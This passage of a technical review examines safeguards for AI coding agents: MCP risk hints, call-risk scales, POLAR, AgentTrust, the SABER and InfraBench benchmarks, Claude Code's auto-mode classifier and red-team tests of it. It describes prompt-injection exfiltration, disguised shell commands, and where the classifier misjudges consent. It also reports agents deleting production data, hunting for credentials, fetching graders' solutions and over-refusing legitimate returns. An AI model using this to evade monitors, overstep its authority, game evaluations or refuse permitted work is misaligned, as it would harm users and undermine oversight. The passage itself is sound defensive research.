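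Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the leak but also limits what the agent can do. An agent that can't read incoming email can't summarise it, and an agent without access to private files isn't much use as an assistant. Restricting where data can go is often the least disruptive option. If the network filter in the example allowed only known websites, the third call would fail even though the model had followed the attacker's instructions. The attacker would then have to find a way to get the data out through one of the allowed sites.

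### Proposals for new hints

Several developers have proposed labels that would help a client detect these combinations. In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or closely related features were open. Of these, Specification Enhancement Proposal 1913 (SEP-1913) is the most relevant to the email example. GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote it after finding gaps while running MCP in production. It would let a server label the data a tool returns, for instance as private. The client could then refuse to pass private data to an open-world tool.

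These labels would still come from the server, so a malicious server could mislabel its data. But they could work in the email example, where the attacker wrote the message but controlled none of the servers. The file server's operator would have no reason to hide that the tax return was private. The client would still have to recognise the figures in the outgoing address, which would be harder if the model had reworded or encoded them. The client could avoid this problem by blocking all open-world calls once private data has entered the context, but that would also block many harmless requests.

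The other proposals were a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces (SEP-1984) and three single hints named `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. Jonathan Hefner, one of the maintainers, objected to an early draft of the governance proposal because he could not see how the new labels would change a client's behaviour. The March post turns this objection into a general test: an annotation that doesn't change what a client does probably doesn't belong in the protocol. A second test in the post is whether a proposed label would still be useful if some servers got it wrong. If not, the proposal needs something enforceable, such as an authorisation check, instead of a hint.

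An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare, Anthropic and other organisations is now reviewing the proposals together. According to its Model Context Protocol page, which lists six proposals, the group can make recommendations but cannot change the specification. A related proposal, SEP-1862, would let a client request labels for a particular call before running it. A shell tool could then be labelled read-only for a call that lists files and destructive for one that deletes them.

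The March post lists SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 as drafts and the three single hints as "Proposal". The protocol's latest revision came out on 28 July, and its list of changes, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), includes no new or changed risk hints.

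## Risk scales that grade each call by its arguments and effects

An agent can use the same database tool to fetch one customer's row, export the whole customer table, or delete it. The tool's name and MCP hints are the same for all three calls, but a harness can grade the whole call, including its arguments.

### The R0 to R3 scale

Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, uses a four-grade scale in a study of agents that run on small language models. The small model proposes each action, and a program called StepGate estimates the chance that the action is wrong. If the chance is too high, a stronger model takes over that step. StepGate tolerates less uncertainty for calls with a higher risk grade. The grades depend on reversibility and blast radius:

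- R0: a read-only call that changes nothing
- R1: a reversible change with low impact
- R2: a change that outsiders can see, or that affects money or privacy
- R3: a destructive action, or one that is difficult to reverse

Claude Code's auto mode, a deployed product, uses three tiers instead. The first three grades in the table below are Younesi's examples, and the other three apply the scale to the database tool.

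| Call | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search a calendar for events in a given period | R0 | Nothing changes |
| Save an email as a draft | R1 | The user can delete the draft |
| Send an email to an outside recipient | R2 | An outsider sees it |
| Database tool: fetch one customer's row | R0 | Nothing changes, and the call returns little data |
| Database tool: export the customer table | R2 | The copy contains every customer's private data |
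| Database tool: drop the customer table | R3 | Only a backup could restore it |

The export is hard to grade. R1 to R3 all describe changes, and an export leaves the database unchanged, so read literally, the scale would make it R0. But Younesi gives a bulk export as an example of a call that can deserve a different grade from a narrow read. The email is also hard to grade. It can't be unsent, which would fit R3, but a single grade has to cover both reversibility and blast radius, so whoever assigns it must decide which matters more.

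The same call can also change grade when the service changes how it handles that call. Deleting a production volume through Railway's API was clearly R3 until Railway introduced its soft delete.

Younesi offers the scale as a research annotation, not a security standard, and the experiments don't show that it improves decisions. On 52 single-step tasks, StepGate succeeded 82.7% of the time both with and without the risk information when it handed over the same share of steps. It took wrong actions graded R2 or higher on 3.8% of tasks with the risk information and 5.8% without it, a difference of one action. Younesi also warns against using StepGate for access control and leaves authorisation to separate fixed rules.

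### How POLAR searches for a way to undo a call

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, try to calculate reversibility. Before a state-changing call runs, their system looks for a sequence of other calls that would undo it. If it finds no sequence that scores highly enough, it refuses the call.

The full design starts with two language-model steps. A router decides whether the user's latest message needs no tools, only read-only tools, or state-changing tools, and only the last kind goes on to the safety check. A parser then turns the request into one or more target states, which list the values that should change. If a customer asks for a later flight, a target state could name the reservation, its flight field and the new flight. POLAR would search for an undo sequence for each target state and admit the action if at least one passed.

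Kang and colleagues tested a version without the router or the parser. It identifies read-only tools from their metadata and checks each proposed state-changing call directly.

For this check, POLAR needs a record of the current state and a description of the tools. The record consists of entries of the form $\mathit{slot}(\text{entity type}, \text{entity ID}) = \text{value}$. POLAR rebuilds it every turn from the database and the calls that have already run, so it doesn't depend on what the model believes has happened. A person, whom the paper calls the curator, writes the description of the tools by hand, using five relations:

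| Relation | Airline example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the change | None | $w$ |
| The tool can reverse its own change while a condition holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another call reverses the change at a cost | Changing flights and paying the fare difference | $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$ |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable | Using a single-use certificate | 0 |
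| The call has an effect outside the system | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

Here $w$ is the curator's confidence in the relation, and $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the size of the loss, such as a cancellation fee. No airline tool has an exact inverse, because rebooking a cancelled trip creates a reservation with a new ID.

An undo sequence $\pi$ is only as good as its worst step $u$, so its score is

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

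POLAR refuses the call if this score is below 0.80 or if no complete sequence exists. For instance, a flight change with a confidence of 0.9 would score 0.81 and pass if the loss were 0.1, but would score 0.72 and fail if the loss were 0.2. POLAR doesn't test the undo sequence or simulate the state after the call, so a passing score means only that the curator's description contains a way to undo the call.

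Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They ran six models in each of the three domains under four conditions, with 150 runs each time. The baseline had no gate. The second condition used a language model as a critic, adapted from the earlier system InferAct. The third used a registry of compensating actions, and the fourth used POLAR.

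POLAR raised the average task score, which runs from 0 to 1, in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. It did best on the airline tasks, where four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 0.351 without a gate, 0.393 with the critic, 0.440 with the registry and 0.462 with POLAR. The two strongest models did worse with POLAR on these tasks.

Retail scores mostly fell, and gpt-oss-120B's dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked this model 150 times when it tried to process the return of a delivered order. A return scores zero because it has effects outside the system, but it is also a normal customer request. Kang and colleagues consider these refusals a plausible explanation for the lower scores.

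Another of their tests casts doubt on the airline gains. They restricted POLAR to exact inverses, which no airline tool has, so the gate refused nearly every state-changing call. Qwen3-8B's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. Blocking these calls can raise the score when the right answer is to leave a booking alone. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that POLAR is better than a simple blocker, and that task scores don't measure prevented harm.

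### AgentTrust's risk levels and verdicts

Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, grades the text of a call and doesn't need a model of the system behind it. The harness passes each call to AgentTrust with one of eleven types:

- reading, writing or deleting a file
- a shell command or other code execution
- a network request, database query or API call
- access to credentials or system configuration
- unknown

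AgentTrust first rewrites disguised shell commands in plain form. An attacker might store `rm`, the command that deletes files, in a variable and then run the variable, which would defeat a simple search for `rm`. AgentTrust then compares the call with 42 risk patterns and 170 rules. It assigns each call one of five risk levels (none, low, medium, high or critical) and one of four verdicts. "Allow" and "warn" let the call run, "block" stops it, and "review" refers it to a person or a second policy.

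A call's arguments can reverse its verdict. In Yang's test scenarios, the correct verdict is "allow" for deleting `./node_modules`, a folder of packages that a developer can download again, but "block" for the same command on the root directory, which contains every file on the machine.

Yang labelled the main test set by a written procedure. An action that nobody can undo without outside help, such as a backup, is at least high risk. The level rises as the action reaches beyond the project folder to the user's other files, the operating system or outside machines. It also rises if the action involves credentials, and sending a credential out is always labelled "block". Otherwise, low-risk actions are labelled "allow", medium-risk actions "warn", and high-risk or critical actions "block". Applied literally, this procedure would block every outgoing email, though Younesi's scale rates sending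 an email only R2.

The main test set has 300 scenarios. Yang compared AgentTrust with a short list of text patterns, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails (a toolkit for filtering chatbot conversations), and the language model DeepSeek-V3 used as a judge. In the results, a false positive is a harmless call that received any verdict other than "allow", and a false negative is a call labelled "block" that could still run.

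| System | Correct verdicts | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 text patterns | 49.3% | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails with DeepSeek-V3 | 44.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% |

Adding DeepSeek-V3 to AgentTrust's rules lowered overall accuracy, but far fewer dangerous calls got through. That would probably be worthwhile for an agent with access to production data, but not for a developer who has to deal with every false alarm. The rules chose the exact risk level in only 73.7% of scenarios, though about half of these errors confused high with critical, which usually leads to the same verdict.

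These results probably overstate AgentTrust's performance, because the same person wrote the rules and assigned the labels. Yang built a second set of 630 scenarios to reduce this problem, but then added rules for the cases AgentTrust had missed and scored the improved version on the same set. The paper reports its accuracy there as 96.7% in one place and 95.4% in another. Neither figure shows how AgentTrust would handle new commands. The second set is more informative about the rewriting step. Removing that step raised the false-negative rate from 6.4% to 15.7%.

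### What each system must know in advance

| System | What someone must supply | What happens to an unknown tool |
|---|---|---|
| R0 to R3 scale | Rules for grading calls | It has no grade until someone adds a rule |
| POLAR | Relations for every state-changing tool, and access to the current state | POLAR refuses the call if the tool changes state |
| AgentTrust | Text patterns for dangerous actions | The call runs if nothing matches, unless the operator changes the default to "review" |

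AgentTrust is easier to add to an existing agent, but it can miss dangers that nobody wrote a pattern for. It would have stopped the PocketOS agent's `curl` command only if a rule had matched something in it, such as the token or the word `volumeDelete`.

POLAR would have refused everything this agent tried, because a shell tool can run any command and no single relation describes how to undo them all. POLAR is better suited to a fixed set of business operations such as bookings and refunds. Even there, the curator attaches relations to whole tools, so POLAR takes less account of a call's arguments than AgentTrust does.

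POLAR can also approve calls it should refuse. If the metadata wrongly describes a state-changing tool as read-only, the call skips the check, as it could with a false `readOnlyHint`. If the curator records how to reverse a change but leaves out that the tool also sends an email, POLAR may classify the call as fully reversible. Kang and colleagues have a prompt that drafts relations for a new tool from its documentation, but POLAR doesn't use the drafts until the curator accepts them. For unfamiliar tools, Younesi recommends combining MCP hints with a local list of approved tools.

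### How SABER records what an agent did

These systems all predict the effects of a call before it runs. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets coding agents finish a task and then examines what happened. Its benchmark has 716 tasks, each in a fresh project inside a Docker container. A test program sets up the files, permissions, and any databases and code history the task needs. It also runs every tool call and records the command, the output, the conversation and safety-relevant changes to the project's state.

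In 289 of the tasks, a malicious instruction is hidden in a project file or a tool's output. Another 186 have no attacker but offer a risky way to do a legitimate job, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the remaining 241, something in the project makes the request unsafe. For example, resetting a database may be routine in development but catastrophic in production, and the agent has to check the project's files to find out which environment it is in.

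SABER counts a violation in any of three cases:

- a command or tool call matches a harmful pattern written for that task
- the recorded changes break a general rule, such as those against destroying files, leaking data or gaining unauthorised access
- a language model that reviews the whole run finds harm that the rules missed

The reviewing model can add violations but cannot remove the ones the rules find. SABER also classifies runs by how they ended. An agent that refuses only after causing harm gets the label "late refusal", and one that refuses when a safe option existed counts as incapable, not safe.

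Hu and colleagues tested 13 models and excluded runs in which the agent was incapable. In the remaining runs, the violation rate ranged from 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1. The average was 70.1% for tasks with hidden instructions, 68.3% for tasks with a risky shortcut and 82.5% for tasks with warnings in the project. Agents therefore caused nearly as many violations without an attacker as with one. Opus 4.6 had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on AgentHarm, an older benchmark that tests whether agents comply with harmful requests, so a model that reliably refuses harmful requests can still choose harmful ways to carry out legitimate ones.

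Every task in SABER contains a hazard, so its violation rates don't apply to everyday work. The rates can also include commands that did no damage, because a command can count as a violation just by matching a pattern. The results do not seem to depend much on the harness. When three harnesses were tested on the same 100 tasks, the average violation rate stayed between 67.8% and 70.5%.

### Action traces and the resulting state

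SABER combines evidence from commands and state changes into one verdict. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the two kinds of evidence separately and finds that they reveal different risks. Each of 18 combinations of agent program and model made three attempts at each of 12 infrastructure tasks, such as repairing a storage cluster. Automated checks examined the final state of the system, and a language model separately reviewed the recorded commands for dangerous actions.

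The command review flagged 27 of 16,511 commands (0.16%), and 22 of these were attempts to find or use the benchmark's grading material. The other five included deleting live data from a database node and disabling a security control across seven machines.

Checks of the resulting state found many more problems. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last (for example, through a restart), and 38.9% of those on cleanup. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it may not be typical.

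State checks can catch an agent's omissions, such as failing to close an incident after fixing its cause, which a command review would miss because there is no command to flag. But a command review can reveal that an agent reached a good result by a bad method. One agent downloaded the published solution twice, which a check of the repaired system could not detect. Gao and colleagues caution that an unflagged command isn't necessarily safe, because many attempts had no command log and the researchers kept no complete record of the commands the review cleared.

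One type of mistake would be hard to catch from the command alone. In a recovery task, recent changes to an SQLite database were still in its write-ahead log, a separate file that holds changes before SQLite copies them into the database. Opening the database to inspect it could cause SQLite to process the log and discard information needed for the recovery, but a classifier that read only the command would probably have graded it R0. Of the 18 combinations, 13 damaged evidence during diagnosis in at least one attempt.

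### Labels for training and testing classifiers

When a person labels calls by reading them, a classifier's accuracy measures its agreement with that person. AgentTrust's 95.0% accuracy means that its rules mostly reproduce Yang's judgements, but Yang and the rules could both wrongly label the SQLite command a harmless read. Running calls in a disposable copy of a realistic system would give better evidence of their effects. The test should record changes to files and databases, record network traffic to catch leaks, and include a restart.

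The correct label also depends on context. A database reset should have one label in development and another in production, so a dataset of bare commands cannot include a correct label for it. Yang gives the example of a `curl` command that uploads whatever another program sends it, which could be a public document or a file of passwords.

The label should reflect what the call put at risk, not just the damage observed, because damage depends partly on luck. The deletion at PocketOS was unsafe even though the company got its data back.

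It should also keep harm separate from permission. The retail returns that POLAR blocked may have been irreversible, but a customer could have asked for them. Kang and colleagues had no independent labels for harm or authorisation, so they could not tell how many of POLAR's 1,745 refusals were mistakes.

Some labels apply to a whole run rather than a single call. If an agent never cleans up, no single call is to blame, and a leak may involve several calls that are each harmless on their own. AgentTrust includes a detector for dangerous sequences, but turning it off did not change accuracy because Yang tested every action in isolation.

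Finally, test sets usually contain a far higher share of dangerous calls than an agent would make in normal use. Dangerous actions make up 55% of Yang's second set, while the review in InfraBench flagged 0.16% of commands. Gao and colleagues don't treat 0.16% as a true risk rate, but it can serve as an example. If 16 of every 10,000 calls were dangerous and AgentTrust had the same error rates as in its main test, it would stop about 15 of them and warn about or stop roughly 230 harmless calls. That is about 15 false alarms for every dangerous call it stopped.

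## Claude Code's auto mode: a model decides which actions may run

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for approval before it edited a file or ran most commands. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions instead of the user. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* describes the launch version as a research preview for Team plans and notes that Anthropic still recommended sandboxed environments. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

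Research gates such as POLAR and AgentTrust grade what a tool call would do. Auto mode's classifier also has to judge whether the user authorised the call, which is the harder task.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic built auto mode because users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to its engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them.

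A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of fatigue. Most prompts concern harmless commands, and if only one in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of them. According to the August post, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts. So users do sometimes object, though people expect to revise plans.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run any command. At some point, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Without a classifier,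 even an imperfect one, those sessions would usually have had no check on actions.

### The three tiers

Most calls never reach the classifier. The first tier allows tools that cannot modify state, such as those that read files, search text or navigate code. It also applies the user's own rules. When auto mode starts, Claude Code sets aside rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, since they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for a particular test command, still apply. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of overly broad rules will always be incomplete.

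The second tier allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later through version control. Such an edit is close to Younesi's R1, a reversible change with low impact. But an edit can be harmless until something runs the file. When the agent tries to run a script it wrote earlier, the classifier is therefore instructed to evaluate the script's contents.

Some files inside a project are too sensitive for this tier. Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, lists protected paths that include git's internal files, shell start-up files and most of Claude Code's own configuration. In auto mode, writes to these paths generally go to the classifier. NVIDIA's guidance is stricter about an agent's configuration files and calls for blocking all writes to them.

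The third tier is everything else, including shell commands, web requests, MCP tools and changes to files outside the project. The classifier checks each call against a list of blocked actions, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. The default block list includes sending sensitive data to outside services, deploying to production, and overwriting shared code history with a force push. By default, the classifier treats only the working directory and the remote repositories already configured for it as trusted. An organisation can add its own domains, storage and services.

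By default, Claude Code doesn't rely on the classifier when it recognises an `rm` command that would delete the home directory or the whole disk. In a terminal, it asks the user and refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes.

A month before the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic described an incident from its internal log that began in much the same way. An agent hit an authentication error and started searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode is designed to block such a search, but it might still not have stopped the agent at PocketOS from reading the token, because opening a file with the ordinary reading tool stays in the first tier.

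The deletion request would have reached the classifier, which might have blocked it even with no information about the volume's contents. The current default rules block the deletion of a stored resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name.

### Two stages and a partial transcript

The classifier runs in two stages. In the first, it generates a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. The call runs unless this stage flags it, in which case the second stage gives the model the same input with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Because only the final instruction differs, the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation. Anthropic launched the classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default model is now Sonnet 5.

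The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. According to the documentation, it also receives the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, which contains standing instructions, and no longer receives read-only lookups such as file reads.

Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the classifier so that it cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. An agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier, or that the target definitely belongs to the agent. These statements could be wrong even if the agent is trying to help.

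Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier because they are the main route for prompt injection. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to a website for "validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never receives the file, so the instruction cannot influence it. It can still block the call, because the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords to an outside address.

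This protection also hides useful context from the classifier. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found it in a query result or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation after testing other inputs. Adding the prose and tool results made the classifier miss more overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Removing the user's messages gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

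Anthropic has since found a safer way to supply some of the missing facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and gives the classifier the result. It also checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination. The harness collects these facts, so they don't depend on the agent's description.

The agent still reads tool results, so a separate program scans them for injected instructions first. The program leaves suspicious text in place and adds a warning to rely on the user's request. An attacker would need to get past this scan, redirect the agent, and have it make a call that the classifier labels both safe and authorised.

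Subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task, need an extra check. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the main agent asks for looks authorised. This is how the finance sub-agent in Surapani and colleagues' invoice example made a payment. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It also reviews the subagent's work when it finishes, but a flag then only adds a warning to the subagent's report.

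### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, along with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. A false alarm usually leads to just one retry, so a long task can continue without the user. A user who disagrees with a block can approve the action from a list of recent refusals, and the agent may then try it again.

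After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limits an agent's attempts to find a version of a forbidden action that the classifier will accept, though the agent may still get several.

An unattended run has no user to ask, and in March Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end such a run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, Claude Code blocks the action but the agent keeps working, so an unattended agent can now continue after repeated refusals. Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier fails to produce a usable verdict.

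### Error rates by stage

In its March post, Anthropic described testing auto mode on three sets of tool calls. The first came from ordinary work by its employees. The second consisted of real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. For the third, Anthropic generated attempts to exfiltrate data. Some of these attempts hid credentials in web addresses, much like the tax-return attack on MCP tools.

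| Test set | Number of calls | Type of error | Stage one alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic exfiltration | 1,000 | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Of 1,000 harmless calls, stage one would flag about 85. Stage two would release 81 of these, leaving 4 blocked. This reduces false alarms from about one in every 12 calls, which would make long unattended tasks impractical, to about one in every 250.

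But stage two also releases some dangerous calls. Stage one missed about 18 of the 1,000 exfiltration attempts and the full system missed 57, so stage two let through about 39 that stage one had caught. Stage one had also flagged more than half of the overeager actions that the full system missed.

The 17% miss rate represents 9 of 52 actions. With so few cases, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 30%. The interval also assumes a random sample of dangerous actions, but this set includes only actions that somebody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune stage one and to compare different inputs for the classifier, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), an independent benchmark paper, adds that vendors' own tests cover one agent on a closed set.

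Outside tests have produced much worse figures. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites one in which the miss rate reached 81% and 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope. The classifier never reviews edits inside the project, for example. A miss rate depends heavily on which actions the testers choose, so neither 81% nor 17% is a general rate. Some outside tests also change the system. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), for instance, uses auto mode as a baseline but runs its classifier on an OpenAI model, so the comparison covers Anthropic's rules and prompt but not the model Anthropic deploys.

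Auto mode's low false-positive rate matters because dangerous calls are rare. As in the earlier AgentTrust illustration, if 16 of every 10,000 calls were dangerous, auto mode would stop about 13 of them and block about 40 harmless calls. That is roughly 3 false alarms for every dangerous call stopped, compared with about 15 for AgentTrust's rules.

### Why most misses were errors about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action, such as a force push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had said to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). Doing so can involve a force push, but the user hadn't mentioned one. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated this as permission for the new one.

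This may explain why the second stage lets so many dangerous calls through. A model that reasons about a flagged call looks for evidence that the user wanted it, and a long session usually contains something that resembles approval. The classifier needs the same reasoning to clear harmless calls, so Anthropic cannot simply tell it to ignore such evidence. In March, Anthropic reported that it had tried rewording the prompt but found no fix worth its drawbacks.

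The current documentation is stricter about consent. The user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. These rules are clearer than a general instruction to follow the user's intent, but a language model still has to apply them.

If the user says "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until the user withdraws the instruction. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check and keeps no separate list of prohibitions, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses older messages in a long session. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anything that must never happen.

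### The study of 1,053 testers

A classifier that misses some dangerous actions may still be better than the person it replaces. To compare them, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor who thought they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

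| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone, because the testers refused about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed.

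The study is also better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because it counts only dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length. Fatigue cannot fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, though, because they refused few of them even early on.

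Part of the explanation may be that the testers worked in an environment built for the study, not in their own codebases, so a deleted database would not have affected them. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. A developer who recognises the name of a production server might do much better. The commands in the study were also clearly dangerous. The hardest cases for auto mode are those where the danger is obvious but it is unclear whether the user consented, and the study doesn't show how people and the classifier would compare on those.

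### Flagged sessions from real use

For its other comparison with human approval, Anthropic used real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

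Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least severity level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode causes serious harm overall. The comparison also wasn't randomised, because auto mode was optional at the time. Anthropic had advised users to review high-stakes infrastructure work themselves. Users who followed this advice would have done their most dangerous work in manual mode, which would raise that mode's rate of serious harm even if both modes were equally safe. The result fits the tester study, but some or all of the difference could come from who chose auto mode and what they used it for, rather than from the classifier.

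### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Two outside organisations tested auto mode against deliberate attacks, each by arrangement with Anthropic. Neither test included human reviewers, so the results don't show whether auto mode does better than a person.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data exfiltration, threats to safety and many other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the repository and clearer rules for handling data. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not received.

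On these new attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but let through about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had already studied, but the improvement on the new ones suggests Anthropic did more than fix specific examples. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

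Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) calls the work a pilot and leaves several design questions open. One is what it means for a user to authorise an action during a task that runs for hours or days. Another is how much a monitor should read, since more context helps it judge an action but also exposes it to prompt injection.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack succeeded if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex with its automatic review.

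This result is weak evidence about the classifier, because auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. Anthropic describes the results as a measurement of the underlying models.

The zero success rate is also less certain than it would be from 720 independent attempts, because ten runs of the same scenario are likely to turn out alike. If they always did, there would in effect be only 72 tests, and zero successes in 72 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and an attacker who adapts to the current system may do better.

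Willison called Anthropic's claims about prompt injection big and wrote that he would "love to believe" them. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode. Rehberger said the attack succeeded most of the time.

### Default settings and production changes

From version 2.1.283, Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode by default on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. Earlier versions do this only on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

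*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which checked version 2.1.322 on 12 November, lists three exceptions that start in manual mode: the `claude -p` command for unattended runs, the Agent SDK for building other programs on Claude Code, and the configuration for organisations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. In the first two, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has provided a way to approve it.

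For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Although the testers did poorly, this advice assumes a careful reviewer, and Anthropic wrote in March that replacing such a reviewer with auto mode would arguably be a step backwards. An engineer who reviews a few commands on a system they know is in a better position than a tester who has already clicked through fifty prompts, though neither of Anthropic's comparisons measured the difference.

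Some companies already divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call when he works on production infrastructure. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, which the agent could not take back.

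Deny rules apply in every permission mode, and users can write rules that always require a prompt. But these rules match a command as written, so an agent may be able to do the same thing with a different command. Users can also combine auto mode with a sandbox, whose limits apply however the command is written.

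## The Codex sandbox: limits set by the operating system

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most commands without review in a sandbox, within limits that the operating system enforces. If a command needs more access, Codex asks a person or a second model for approval. OpenAI's article *Inside the Codex sandbox* (18 November 2026) explains how the company chose the default limits and which risks remain.

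### The default workspace profile

A permission profile is a named set of rules that set which files a command can read or change and which network destinations it can reach. Codex has three built-in profiles. `:read-only` lets commands inspect files, `:workspace` also lets them edit the project, and `:danger-full-access` removes the sandbox's limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends write access for folders under version control and read-only access for others. This is sensible because version control can undo a bad edit.

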